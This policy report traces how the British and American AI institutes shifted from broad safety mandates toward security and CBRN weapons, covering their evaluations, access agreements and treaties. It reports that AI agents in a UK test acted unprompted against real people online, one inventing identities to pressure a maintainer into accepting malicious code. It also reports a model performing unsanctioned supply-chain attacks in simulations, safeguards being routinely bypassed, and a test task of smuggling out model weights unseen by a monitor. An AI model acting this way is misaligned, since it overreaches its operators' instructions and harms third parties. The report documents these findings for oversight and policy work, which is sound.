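# AI safety institutes' shift toward security, and the prospects for international cooperation on CBRN threats

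## What AI safety institutes do and what CBRN threats are

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments followed. The institutes first set out to study a broad range of harms, from biased decisions to AI systems that escape human control. In 2025 the British and American institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names and made national security their priority, especially cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The British institute is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence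 (CAISSI).

The change raises the questions of why the institutes' mandates, the tasks their governments gave them, narrowed and whether governments, including rivals, can agree more easily on the narrower agenda. Agreement may be easier because hardly any government wants a terrorist group to acquire a nerve agent, while governments differ a good deal over what counts as a biased answer. But work on weapons also relies on secret information, which governments are slow to share.

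### Institutes and regulators

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the earliest institutes and found that all were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI rather than AI in general. None had regulatory powers. An AI safety institute can mostly only ask a company to do something, whereas a regulator can order it to and punish it for refusing. The institutes' work centred on evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and how it behaves. They also did research, helped write standards and cooperated with one another.

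In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the first step is to understand what advanced systems can do, and regulation comes later, informed by what the institute learns. techUK (2024), the trade association of Britain's technology industry, explained that the institute's tests serve as early warnings and that developers still choose whether to release a model. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) maintained this approach, stating that the institute wants to help write technical standards and is not seeking to impose requirements.

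The European Union's AI Office is the exception because it is also a regulator. Its safety unit does much the same testing work as the other institutes. The office can also request information from companies that provide models and apply sanctions under the EU's AI Act, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site.

In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked the two companies to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access was restored after 17 days, and notes that UK AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and would need new legislation to get one. Even that power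 might not have settled the matter, since both companies are American.

### One evaluation, from access to report

Institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In autumn 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested one of them, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model is long out of date, but NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* makes it possible to follow the work most of the way through. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the Commerce Department agency that housed the American institute.)

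Testing starts with an access agreement, and the recent American ones best show what a company may grant. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these allow government staff to test models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking account holders. Testing without them shows what the model can do, and so what a hostile user could get by bypassing them. However, the results do not describe the product that the public uses, as UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions about its own findings.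 By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

Next the evaluators choose their tests. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute was renamed, describes a process that begins by setting out the chain of events through which a model's ability could lead to harm, and who would be using it. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, the test questions should sound like an inexperienced person's. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, evaluators spend another week or two testing manually. If those results are also worrying, the institute moves to full red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. This can take several weeks.

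The top tier can also include a human uplift study. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools, such as a search engine. Researchers give people a harmless task that resembles part of the dangerous one, let some of them use the AI system, and compare their results with those of people who have only the internet. Such a study provides the most direct evidence on misuse short of a real attack, but it is slow and hard to design well, so institutes rely on automated tests and hope that the results match what a human study would have found.

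The two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, cyber skills, and software and AI development, and tried to break its safeguards. They asked it questions, gave it multi-step tasks to carry out with software tools, and had scientists probe it by hand. They also ran the same tests on three earlier models. On the American institute's biology questions, the new model did about as well as the older ones and in most cases much worse than human experts, though it sometimes beat them when it could use specialist software. It solved 32.5% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, against 35% for the best of the older models. On the British institute's apprentice-level tasks, it did better than its predecessors, with 36% against 29%. Both institutes could routinely get past its safeguards. These scores reveal little about current models, which SecureBio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing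 Report*, found to be far above the median expert on difficult biology questions.

The report goes to the developer first. Anthropic had the findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024, and the public got a summary on 19 November. UK AISI left its biology results out of the summary. Such gaps are common. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, observes that evaluators publish results on biological and chemical risks in uneven detail or, because the results are sensitive, not at all.

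Evaluations do not end in a pass or fail. UK AISI considers the science too young to certify a model as safe, because tests can prove that a model is able to complete a dangerous task but not that it is unable to. A model that fails may only have needed better instructions or tools, and an evaluator with two weeks will not try everything that a determined attacker would. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers often get limited access, information and time.

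SecureBio, a non-government group that tests models for biological risk, reports that it received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent first findings on 30 October and a final report on 13 November, and that OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio's first findings showed that, with the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused one class of dangerous request. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time. Voluntary testing can therefore change a product, at least when the developer wants to know about problems. But only 22 days passed between SecureBio receiving the model and its release, and a 17-day delay like the one in September would have used up most of that time.

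### Safety and security

The institutes originally used "safety" to mean preventing harm from any cause, including accidents, bias, and loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Security means preventing harm by hostile actors, such as criminals, terrorists, and foreign states. A recruitment tool that marks down women's applications is a safety problem but not a security problem, because no hostile actor is involved. A gang using a chatbot to write malware is a security problem and also a safety problem in the broad sense.

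Engineers often use "security" more narrowly than the governments that renamed their institutes. Bengio and colleagues define the security of an AI system as its resilience to interference, such as a cyberattack on it or the theft of its code. The governments meant protecting the country from people who use AI to attack it.

The line is hard to maintain in practice, and the clearest example comes from UK AISI. In July 2026 it was running a routine test in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had to solve a cybersecurity puzzle. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that agents took on the open internet against real people and organisations, without being told to, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious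 code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm. It conceded that its set-up had contributed, because staff had allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters and, in some runs, given the agent a faulty task description.

No hostile person was behind the incident, but to the maintainer it looked like a cyberattack, which is a security matter. The institute stopped the runs within about an hour of noticing, so the incident falls short of loss of control, but it is the same sort of failure on a small scale. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), resumed most evaluations around the end of September under tighter controls.

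By then the institute had begun to test for the behaviour on purpose. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute ran the model through simulated cyber exercises to see whether it would go beyond its instructions. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Most researchers would call this kind of testing safety work, although the institute has "security" in its name.

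A safety failure can also be a security problem. The defect that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra arose by accident in training and was clearly a safety failure, but it mattered because a hostile user could have exploited it.

### Why the four kinds of weapon differ for AI

CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) is a military and emergency-planning term for weapons that have little in common except the dread they cause. Chemical weapons poison people. Biological weapons infect them or use toxins that living things produce. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, while nuclear weapons cause one. All of them require knowledge, materials and equipment, but in very different proportions. A chatbot can supply only knowledge, so its importance depends on how much a lack of knowledge was holding the attacker back.

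The basic physics of nuclear weapons has been public for decades. The main barrier to building one is obtaining the nuclear material, which requires industrial plants that only states have managed to build. Advice from an AI system does not get a small group past that barrier. AI also adds little to the threat of radiological weapons, because they demand little expertise. Controls on the radioactive sources that hospitals and industry use protect the public from them.

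Chemical weapons fall in between. Much of the chemistry is published, but governments control key ingredients, and producing a usable quantity without an accident takes skill and proper facilities. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained chemists when it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the sect had hoped, and the sect's attempts at biological weapons killed nobody.

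AI could matter most for biological threats. An infectious agent multiplies by itself, so quantity is less of an obstacle, and much of the equipment is common in research laboratories. Lack of knowledge is therefore a larger part of what holds an attacker back, along with some controls on materials, such as the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. However, much of the knowledge is practical skill that people learn through laboratory work, and nobody is sure how much of it an AI system can convey. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the 2026 report finds that AI lowers barriers by explaining and troubleshooting laboratory work, but that practical obstacles leave the increase in real-world risk very uncertain. Bengio and colleagues also describe an ongoing dispute over whether AI mainly makes novices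 capable or experts faster, which matters for policy because there are vastly more novices. They add that evaluators have given less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Once it is released, the developer can no longer control its use, and users can remove many of its safeguards. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. These figures are for cyber skills, and the gap in biology may differ. If it is similar, safeguards on the leading American models delay free access to comparable abilities by a few months. Chinese companies developed both open-weight models, which is one reason an agreement among Western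 institutes alone would leave a large gap in coverage.

### The rules that already exist

Governments do not start from nothing. They have had rules on most of these weapons for decades.

| Rule | Date | Members | What it forbids | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | Opened 1972, in force 1975 | Nearly 190 states | Developing, making, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins for other than peaceful purposes | None |
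| Chemical Weapons Convention | Opened 1993, in force 1997 | 193 states | Developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons; members must destroy any they hold | Yes, by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Opened 1968, in force 1970 | About 190 states; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined | Acquiring nuclear weapons, for all members but the five recognised nuclear powers, which may not help others to get them | Yes, in states without nuclear weapons: safeguards (accounting and inspections) by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
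| Security Council Resolution 1540 | 2004 | Binds all UN members | Helping non-state actors to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons; states must pass and enforce laws against it | None; states report to a committee |

Radiological weapons have no comparable ban of their own. None of the four texts mentions AI, but their bans apply however a weapon is made, so a pathogen weaponised with a chatbot's help is as illegal as any other weaponised pathogen. The texts have no rules on who may release an AI model, what tests must come first, or which safeguards it needs.

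Inspectors need things to count, such as stocks of nuclear material, or chemical weapons and the plants that can make them. Biological research offers much less to count, which is partly why the BWC has no inspectors, and an AI model that anyone can copy offers even less. No international body checks whether states comply with the BWC, even though biology is the field where AI may help an attacker most.

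## 2023 to 2024: institutes founded with broad mandates

Britain's institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. Foundation models are large general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* presented the taskforce mainly as economic policy. It would give Britain its own AI capabilities, bring the technology into public services and keep the country competitive. Safety mattered largely because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they distrusted.

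By September the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and asked it to assess the risks of the most capable models. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, gave two examples in the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023): a model good at writing software could make cyberattacks worse, and one good at biology could increase biological threats. Before the taskforce became an AI safety institute, its advisory board already included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and two other senior national security officials, along with AI researchers and a family doctor. By then the taskforce had also borrowed the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to develop tests of AI's social effects.

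When Hogarth started in June 2023, the responsible ministry employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. By the end of October, Hogarth (2023) reported that the research team had tripled its capacity and had 11 partner organisations, working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The following May, the UK AI Safety Institute (2024) reported that it had more than 30 technical researchers.

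### The Bletchley summit

On 1 and 2 November 2023 Sunak hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a joint declaration, as did the European Union. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. They worried about both deliberate misuse and systems that humans fail to control, and they also wanted governments to address fairness, bias and privacy. They agreed to cooperate on identifying risks and to develop policies at home, but the declaration set no rules.

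The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* put misuse and loss of control on the agenda and left bias, misinformation and job losses to other international forums and national governments. The declaration was broader than this planned agenda, as texts that need the agreement of 28 countries often are.

China endorsed the declaration but did not join the summit's plan for testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten company participants that backed government involvement in testing new models. Neither China nor any Chinese company is among them. From the start, many more governments agreed that AI was dangerous than were prepared to test models together.

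### What the two governments asked for

Sunak's government turned the taskforce into UK AISI on the summit's second day. The UK government gave it four areas to evaluate, and expected the list to grow:

- Misuse, including help with "cyber-criminality, biological or chemical science, human persuasion", large disinformation campaigns and acquiring weapons.
- Effects on society, including privacy, discrimination, "biased outputs and reasoning, impacts on democracy and trust in institutions".
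- The strength of models' safeguards and their protection against theft.
- Loss of control, including the ability to deceive operators or copy itself without help.

The same paper defined AI safety as preventing harms that "could be deliberate or accidental". It used "AI security" in the engineers' narrower sense of protecting AI systems from attack. It also argued that only governments could run national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Academics and companies can measure bias, but few of them know which technical obstacles hold up a weapons programme. This reasoning already supported a narrower mandate, if the institute was to concentrate on work that others could not do.

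In the United States, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on AI two days before the summit. The order warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation", displace workers, weaken competition and endanger national security. Its definition of the most worrying models was narrower, covering large models that could make CBRN weapons much easier for non-experts to obtain, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The order gave NIST 270 days to produce guidance on safe development and to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, naming cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. It also asked the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, for tools to detect nuclear, chemical and biological threats in model outputs.

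Vice President Kamala Harris announced US AISI during her trip to Britain for the summit. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the institute would evaluate and reduce "dangerous capabilities". It would also write technical guidance for regulators on labelling AI-made content, protecting privacy, and "identifying and mitigating against harmful algorithmic discrimination". In *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the US Department of Commerce likewise promised work on both emerging risks and known impacts.

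| Concern | British founding paper | US executive order | White House announcement of US AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological threats | Named | Named | Only as "dangerous capabilities" |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Only as "weapons acquisition" | Named | Only as "dangerous capabilities" |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | Only as "dangerous capabilities" |
| Loss of control | Named | Named | Only as "dangerous capabilities" |
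| Bias and discrimination | Named | Named | Named |
| Disinformation | Named | Named | Through labelling of AI-made content |
| Privacy | Named | Named | Named |

Security threats were part of both mandates in 2023, although someone reading only the White House announcement could have missed them. The order applied to the whole government, so not every concern in it was a task for US AISI. Security threats and social harms also led to different kinds of work. US AISI would test for dangerous capabilities but mostly write guidance on discrimination. Britain planned to test for both, and expected to run some of the social tests after release, using data on how people used the models.

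Biden's order also told the Commerce Department to require companies to report on their most powerful models, including the results of their own safety tests. Neither institute had a compulsory element like this. The initial threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training, but it was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Biology was the only field with its own threshold. NIST records that President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the reporting requirement.

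The two governments funded their institutes very differently. Britain promised to keep annual funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, if the institute still needed it, and said its initial £100 million was more than any other country was spending on AI safety. Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on US AISI in the 2024 financial year. These figures date from the time and cover different periods, but they help explain why the American institute relied so much on other agencies and outside partners. A year after Biden's order, the US Department of Commerce counted about 280 members in the institute's consortium of companies, universities and other groups.

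### Other governments follow

Japan opened an institute in February 2024 inside its Information-technology Promotion Agency. In May, Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its institute. Singapore had agreed to partner with UK AISI when UK AISI launched, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and South Korea opened one the same month at a state electronics research institute. The European Commission set up the AI Office in early 2024 and planned for about 140 staff, many of whom would enforce the AI Act or promote the AI industry rather than test models.

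These bodies also began with broad agendas. Japan's first guide to evaluating AI safety, from September 2024, covered fairness, privacy and misinformation as well as security. South Korea's institute set out to study misuse, technical failures and loss of control. Several of these governments joined the Network, which ministers agreed on in Seoul in May 2024 and which first met in San Francisco that November. The leading developers were mostly American, however, and gave access to their unreleased models mainly to the British and American institutes.

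### The 2024 agreements and joint tests

By early 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute had begun testing models before release, relying on access that companies had promised Sunak. US AISI obtained its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to major new models before and after release, joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and feedback that US AISI would give the companies in collaboration with UK AISI. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding.

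The US and UK institutes then jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the autumn and OpenAI's o1, with results for o1 published on 18 December. *US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (2024) describes the method used for Claude. Staff first ran each test on practice tasks, checked the results for faults that might be holding the model back, and fixed them before running the full set. In many tests the model worked as an agent. It received a task and a list of tools, proposed a command, received the result and tried again until it finished or ran out of steps.

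For biology, US AISI used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Claude did poorly against human experts except at reading tables from scientific papers, but with specialist software it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 did about as well as the best of the earlier models on most of the biology questions, and it also improved with software. UK AISI again did not publish its own biology results.

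The other capability scores appear below, each beside the best score from the models that the institutes used for comparison.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving other AI models (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
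| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of these differences are too small to mean much. On the 40 public challenges, Claude solved 13 and its best rival 14. But o1 solved every challenge that any other model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. In the British cybersecurity tests, though, o1 scored well below the best older model. NIST reported that the version of o1 the institutes received had trouble using tools, so they had to adapt their software to help it recover from errors. A better-tuned version might have scored higher.

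Another reason for caution is that scores for the same models changed between the two tests. The institutes compared o1 with the four models they had covered in the Claude test, including Claude itself. None of the four scored above 36% on Britain's apprentice-level tasks in the first test, but the best of them scored 46% in the second. Their best score for improving other AI models fell from 57% to 49%. NIST and UK AISI published the two sets of results a month apart. The evaluators had probably changed how they ran the tests, which suggests that a score from this period depended about as much on the testing set-up as on the model.

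The institutes were open about the limits of their tests. For instance, they spent much less on running the models than hiring people for the same work would have cost, so the scores may have understated what a well-funded user could do.

Neither joint test had a section on bias, disinformation or other effects on society. The o1 test covered the same fields as the Claude test, apart from safeguards. The two institutes spent their few weeks with an unreleased model mostly on questions that a security agency would ask, while Biden was still president and both institutes still had "safety" in their names. This does not prove that they had abandoned the rest of their mandates, since Britain had planned to study some social effects after release, and American work on them continued in written guidance. In July 2024 NIST published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models and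 a guide to twelve risks of generative AI, from information about CBRN weapons to bias and false content.

### Security agencies join the testing

Those agencies soon took part in testing. Specialists from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, and the government's cybersecurity agency helped US AISI with its cyber tests of o1. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

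US AISI formalized the arrangement on 20 November 2024 with the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health as the first members, with US AISI as chair. Ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories took part. The members would develop tests together, assess national security risks and try to break models' safeguards. Their work would include all four CBRN threats, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

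TRAINS gave the institute access to weapons expertise that it could not easily have built on its own budget. NIST is a standards agency, and the defence and energy departments hold most of the government's knowledge of weapons, much of it classified. A biology test written by outside academics can show whether a model answers hard questions, but a weapons specialist is better placed to judge whether the answers would help an attacker.

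The taskforce carried out a National Security Memorandum that Biden had issued in October. The memorandum also made US AISI the government's main contact for AI companies on voluntary testing. When NIST announced the taskforce, it wrote of keeping America's lead in AI and stopping adversaries from misusing American technology, language that would also have fit the Trump administration. That administration kept the taskforce, which by May 2026 had participants from more than ten agencies.

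## 2025: what the institutes dropped and what they kept

By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes were spending most of their time with unreleased models on questions a security agency would ask. Their governments then rewrote the institutes' mandates too, Britain in February 2025 and the United States in June.

### Britain renames its institute

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, announced the new name, AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after an AI summit in Paris. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes including fraud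 and child sexual abuse. The government added that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It did not mention nuclear or radiological weapons, which fits the view that AI adds little to those threats.

The institute's mandate shrank in one area but expanded to cover more types of crime. The 2023 founding paper included plans to test whether AI systems could help with cybercrime, but it did not list fraud or child sexual abuse as priorities. Kyle created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing, and made AI-generated images of child sexual abuse one of its early subjects. The institute would also work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research body. Ian Hogarth, still the institute's chair, spoke of a "deepening partnership" with the national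 security community, which had been represented on the advisory board since 2023.

On 24 February, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) repeated that the institute would not focus on bias or free speech. In a milder written statement the same day, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said that neither free speech nor "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination" was at the centre of the institute's work. On that wording, the institute could still do some work on bias, as long as it was not central. He also treated bias as a matter for someone to decide, whereas the founding paper had treated it as something to measure.

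Both documents kept loss of control in the mandate without using the phrase. Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and wrote that Britain could not ignore these risks. He also told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

### The American institute becomes CAISI

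Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, and though the complaint fits Biden's reporting requirement a little better, Trump had already revoked that requirement in January.

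CAISI kept most of the practical arrangements. It stayed inside NIST and would continue to make voluntary agreements with developers and work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. Its tests were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick did not define "demonstrable". A strict reading would exclude dangers not yet shown in practice, above all loss of control, which his statement does not mention. It mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only as a possible defect of adversaries' systems. It also omits discrimination, privacy and the labelling of AI-made content, which were all prominent when Vice President Harris announced the institute.

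Some of CAISI's tasks had little to do with safety. It would compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and track the adoption of foreign AI. It would also represent the United States abroad, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This last task is awkward for a member of the Network because another member, the EU's AI Office, enforces rules on American companies.

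In July, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) also called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks together with their developers, and to help write standards for teams that respond to cyber incidents, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication. Bullock's *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) praises the section on these evaluations. That section warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including from CBRN weapons and explosives. "May pose" sets a lower bar than "demonstrable", because evaluators can look for a danger before anyone has shown that it exists.

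Another July task was political. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, quotes an instruction to test Chinese frontier models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". This revived a kind of bias testing, now concerned with a foreign government's politics instead of discrimination. The White House also wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. *Trump’s Plan for AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. In January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) still described CAISI's job in Lutnick's terms.

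The shift toward security hardly shows in the one-sentence missions of the UK AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. Both cover advanced AI in general, and neither mentions security. The shift is much clearer in longer official texts.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| British mission | "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI" | "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" |
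| British scope | "Both AI safety and security are in scope" | "serious AI risks with security implications" |
| Bias (Britain) | Tests for "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination" | "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" |
| Loss of control (Britain) | "humanity losing control of AI completely" | Risks "from the models themselves" |
| Dangers to test (US) | "dangerous capabilities" | "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
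| Bias (US) | "identifying and mitigating against harmful algorithmic discrimination" | Nothing in June; in July, tests of Chinese models for party "talking points and censorship" |

### Words and work

"The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," Kyle said in February 2025, and Hogarth added that its focus "from the start has been on security". But Adam Beaumont, who became director later that year, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit" (Beaumont, 2025).

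Beaumont's version describes the mandate accurately. When Sunak launched the institute, the UK government promised that it would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. But Kyle was talking about the institute's work, and his version is easier to defend as a description of that.

In May 2025, three months after the renaming, the UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* listed six risk areas. Only three follow directly from Kyle's announcement: cyber misuse, criminal misuse, and "dual-use science", meaning scientific abilities that can serve both good and harmful ends. Of the other three, "autonomous systems" is largely the institute's term for loss of control, and "human influence" covers manipulation, deception and emotional attachment to chatbots. "Societal resilience", which the institute described as a new activity for 2025, deals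 with effects on whole economies and institutions, such as overreliance on AI, unstable markets and changes in employment. Its addition suggests that the institute had not given up on harm to society.

Work on loss of control continued and in some respects grew. Staff wrote 50 tasks to test the component skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, the system had to complete a legitimate job while smuggling out a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, without a second AI system noticing. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked self-replication and other autonomous skills alongside cyber, chemistry and biology. It found that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

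The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists many other projects. In October 2025 the institute released a library for experiments on controlling AI systems that may be working against their operators. In February 2026 it announced grants for 60 projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, and new partners brought the fund behind them to £27 million. In April it reported tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. On the day of the renaming, Meyer (2025) judged in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on AI running out of control. That was a fair reading of the press release, which does not mention the danger, but Kyle's letter and the institute's later work contradict it.

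The institute also continued its social research. Beaumont counted among the year's achievements a study of what makes AI persuasive, which had over 76,000 participants and appeared in the journal *Science*. The institute also studied how the phrasing of a question affects a model's tendency to flatter the user, which is no more a threat to national security than bias is. Other research covered whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when people ask, and how much they raise productivity at work.

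UK AISI publishes least on chemistry and biology, the subject Kyle put first. Since the renaming, it has given the "Chem-Bio" label to only two posts, both from 26 October 2026, and the "Human Influence" label to four. In November 2026 it gave seven examples of its research areas, which did not include chemistry or biology. Three of the seven (alignment, control and autonomy) concerned AI systems that misbehave by themselves. Publications are a poor guide to effort here, though. The institute withheld the details of its dual-use science from the research agenda, and Beaumont mentions joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic that found dozens of weaknesses in the companies' safeguards against biological misuse. Outsiders cannot tell how the institute divides its £66 million a year.

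Bias is not one of the six risk areas, and no title on the institute's list of posts mentions it, before the renaming or after. The institute's closest work was a grant programme from October 2024 on the wider effects of AI. Meyer noted that it had invited applications on topics such as how AI might reinforce biases in transport or emergency services. The institute announced 20 recipients in April 2025. Kyle was therefore right about most of the work, but his government did cancel a plan to work on bias, which the institute had done little to carry out, at least in public.

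CAISI's published work has stayed closer to its new mandate. In July 2026, for instance, CAISI and UK AISI reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American closed models in hacking skills. That evaluation covers two of Lutnick's priorities, cybersecurity and foreign AI.

### Ten institutes compared

Most institutes did not follow the British and American ones in shifting toward security, though the renaming of those two made the shift look general. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan from Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening the country's own institute, surveys the major countries' institutes under a heading about their emphasis on "security" and "standards", but its examples of institutes that had changed course are the British and American ones.

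| Body | Direction | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Narrowed | Excluded bias; put weapons, cyberattacks and crime first |
| United States | Narrowed | Left out discrimination and privacy; put security and foreign models first |
| France (INESIA) | Began with a security element | Founded in January 2025; the prime minister's defence and security secretariat helps to run it |
| Japan | Stayed broad and added security | Plans weapons tests beside work on deepfakes and bias |
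| South Korea | Stayed broad | Its law keeps the name and a general safety role |
| Singapore | Stayed broad | Kept its name; works with researchers on practical guidance |
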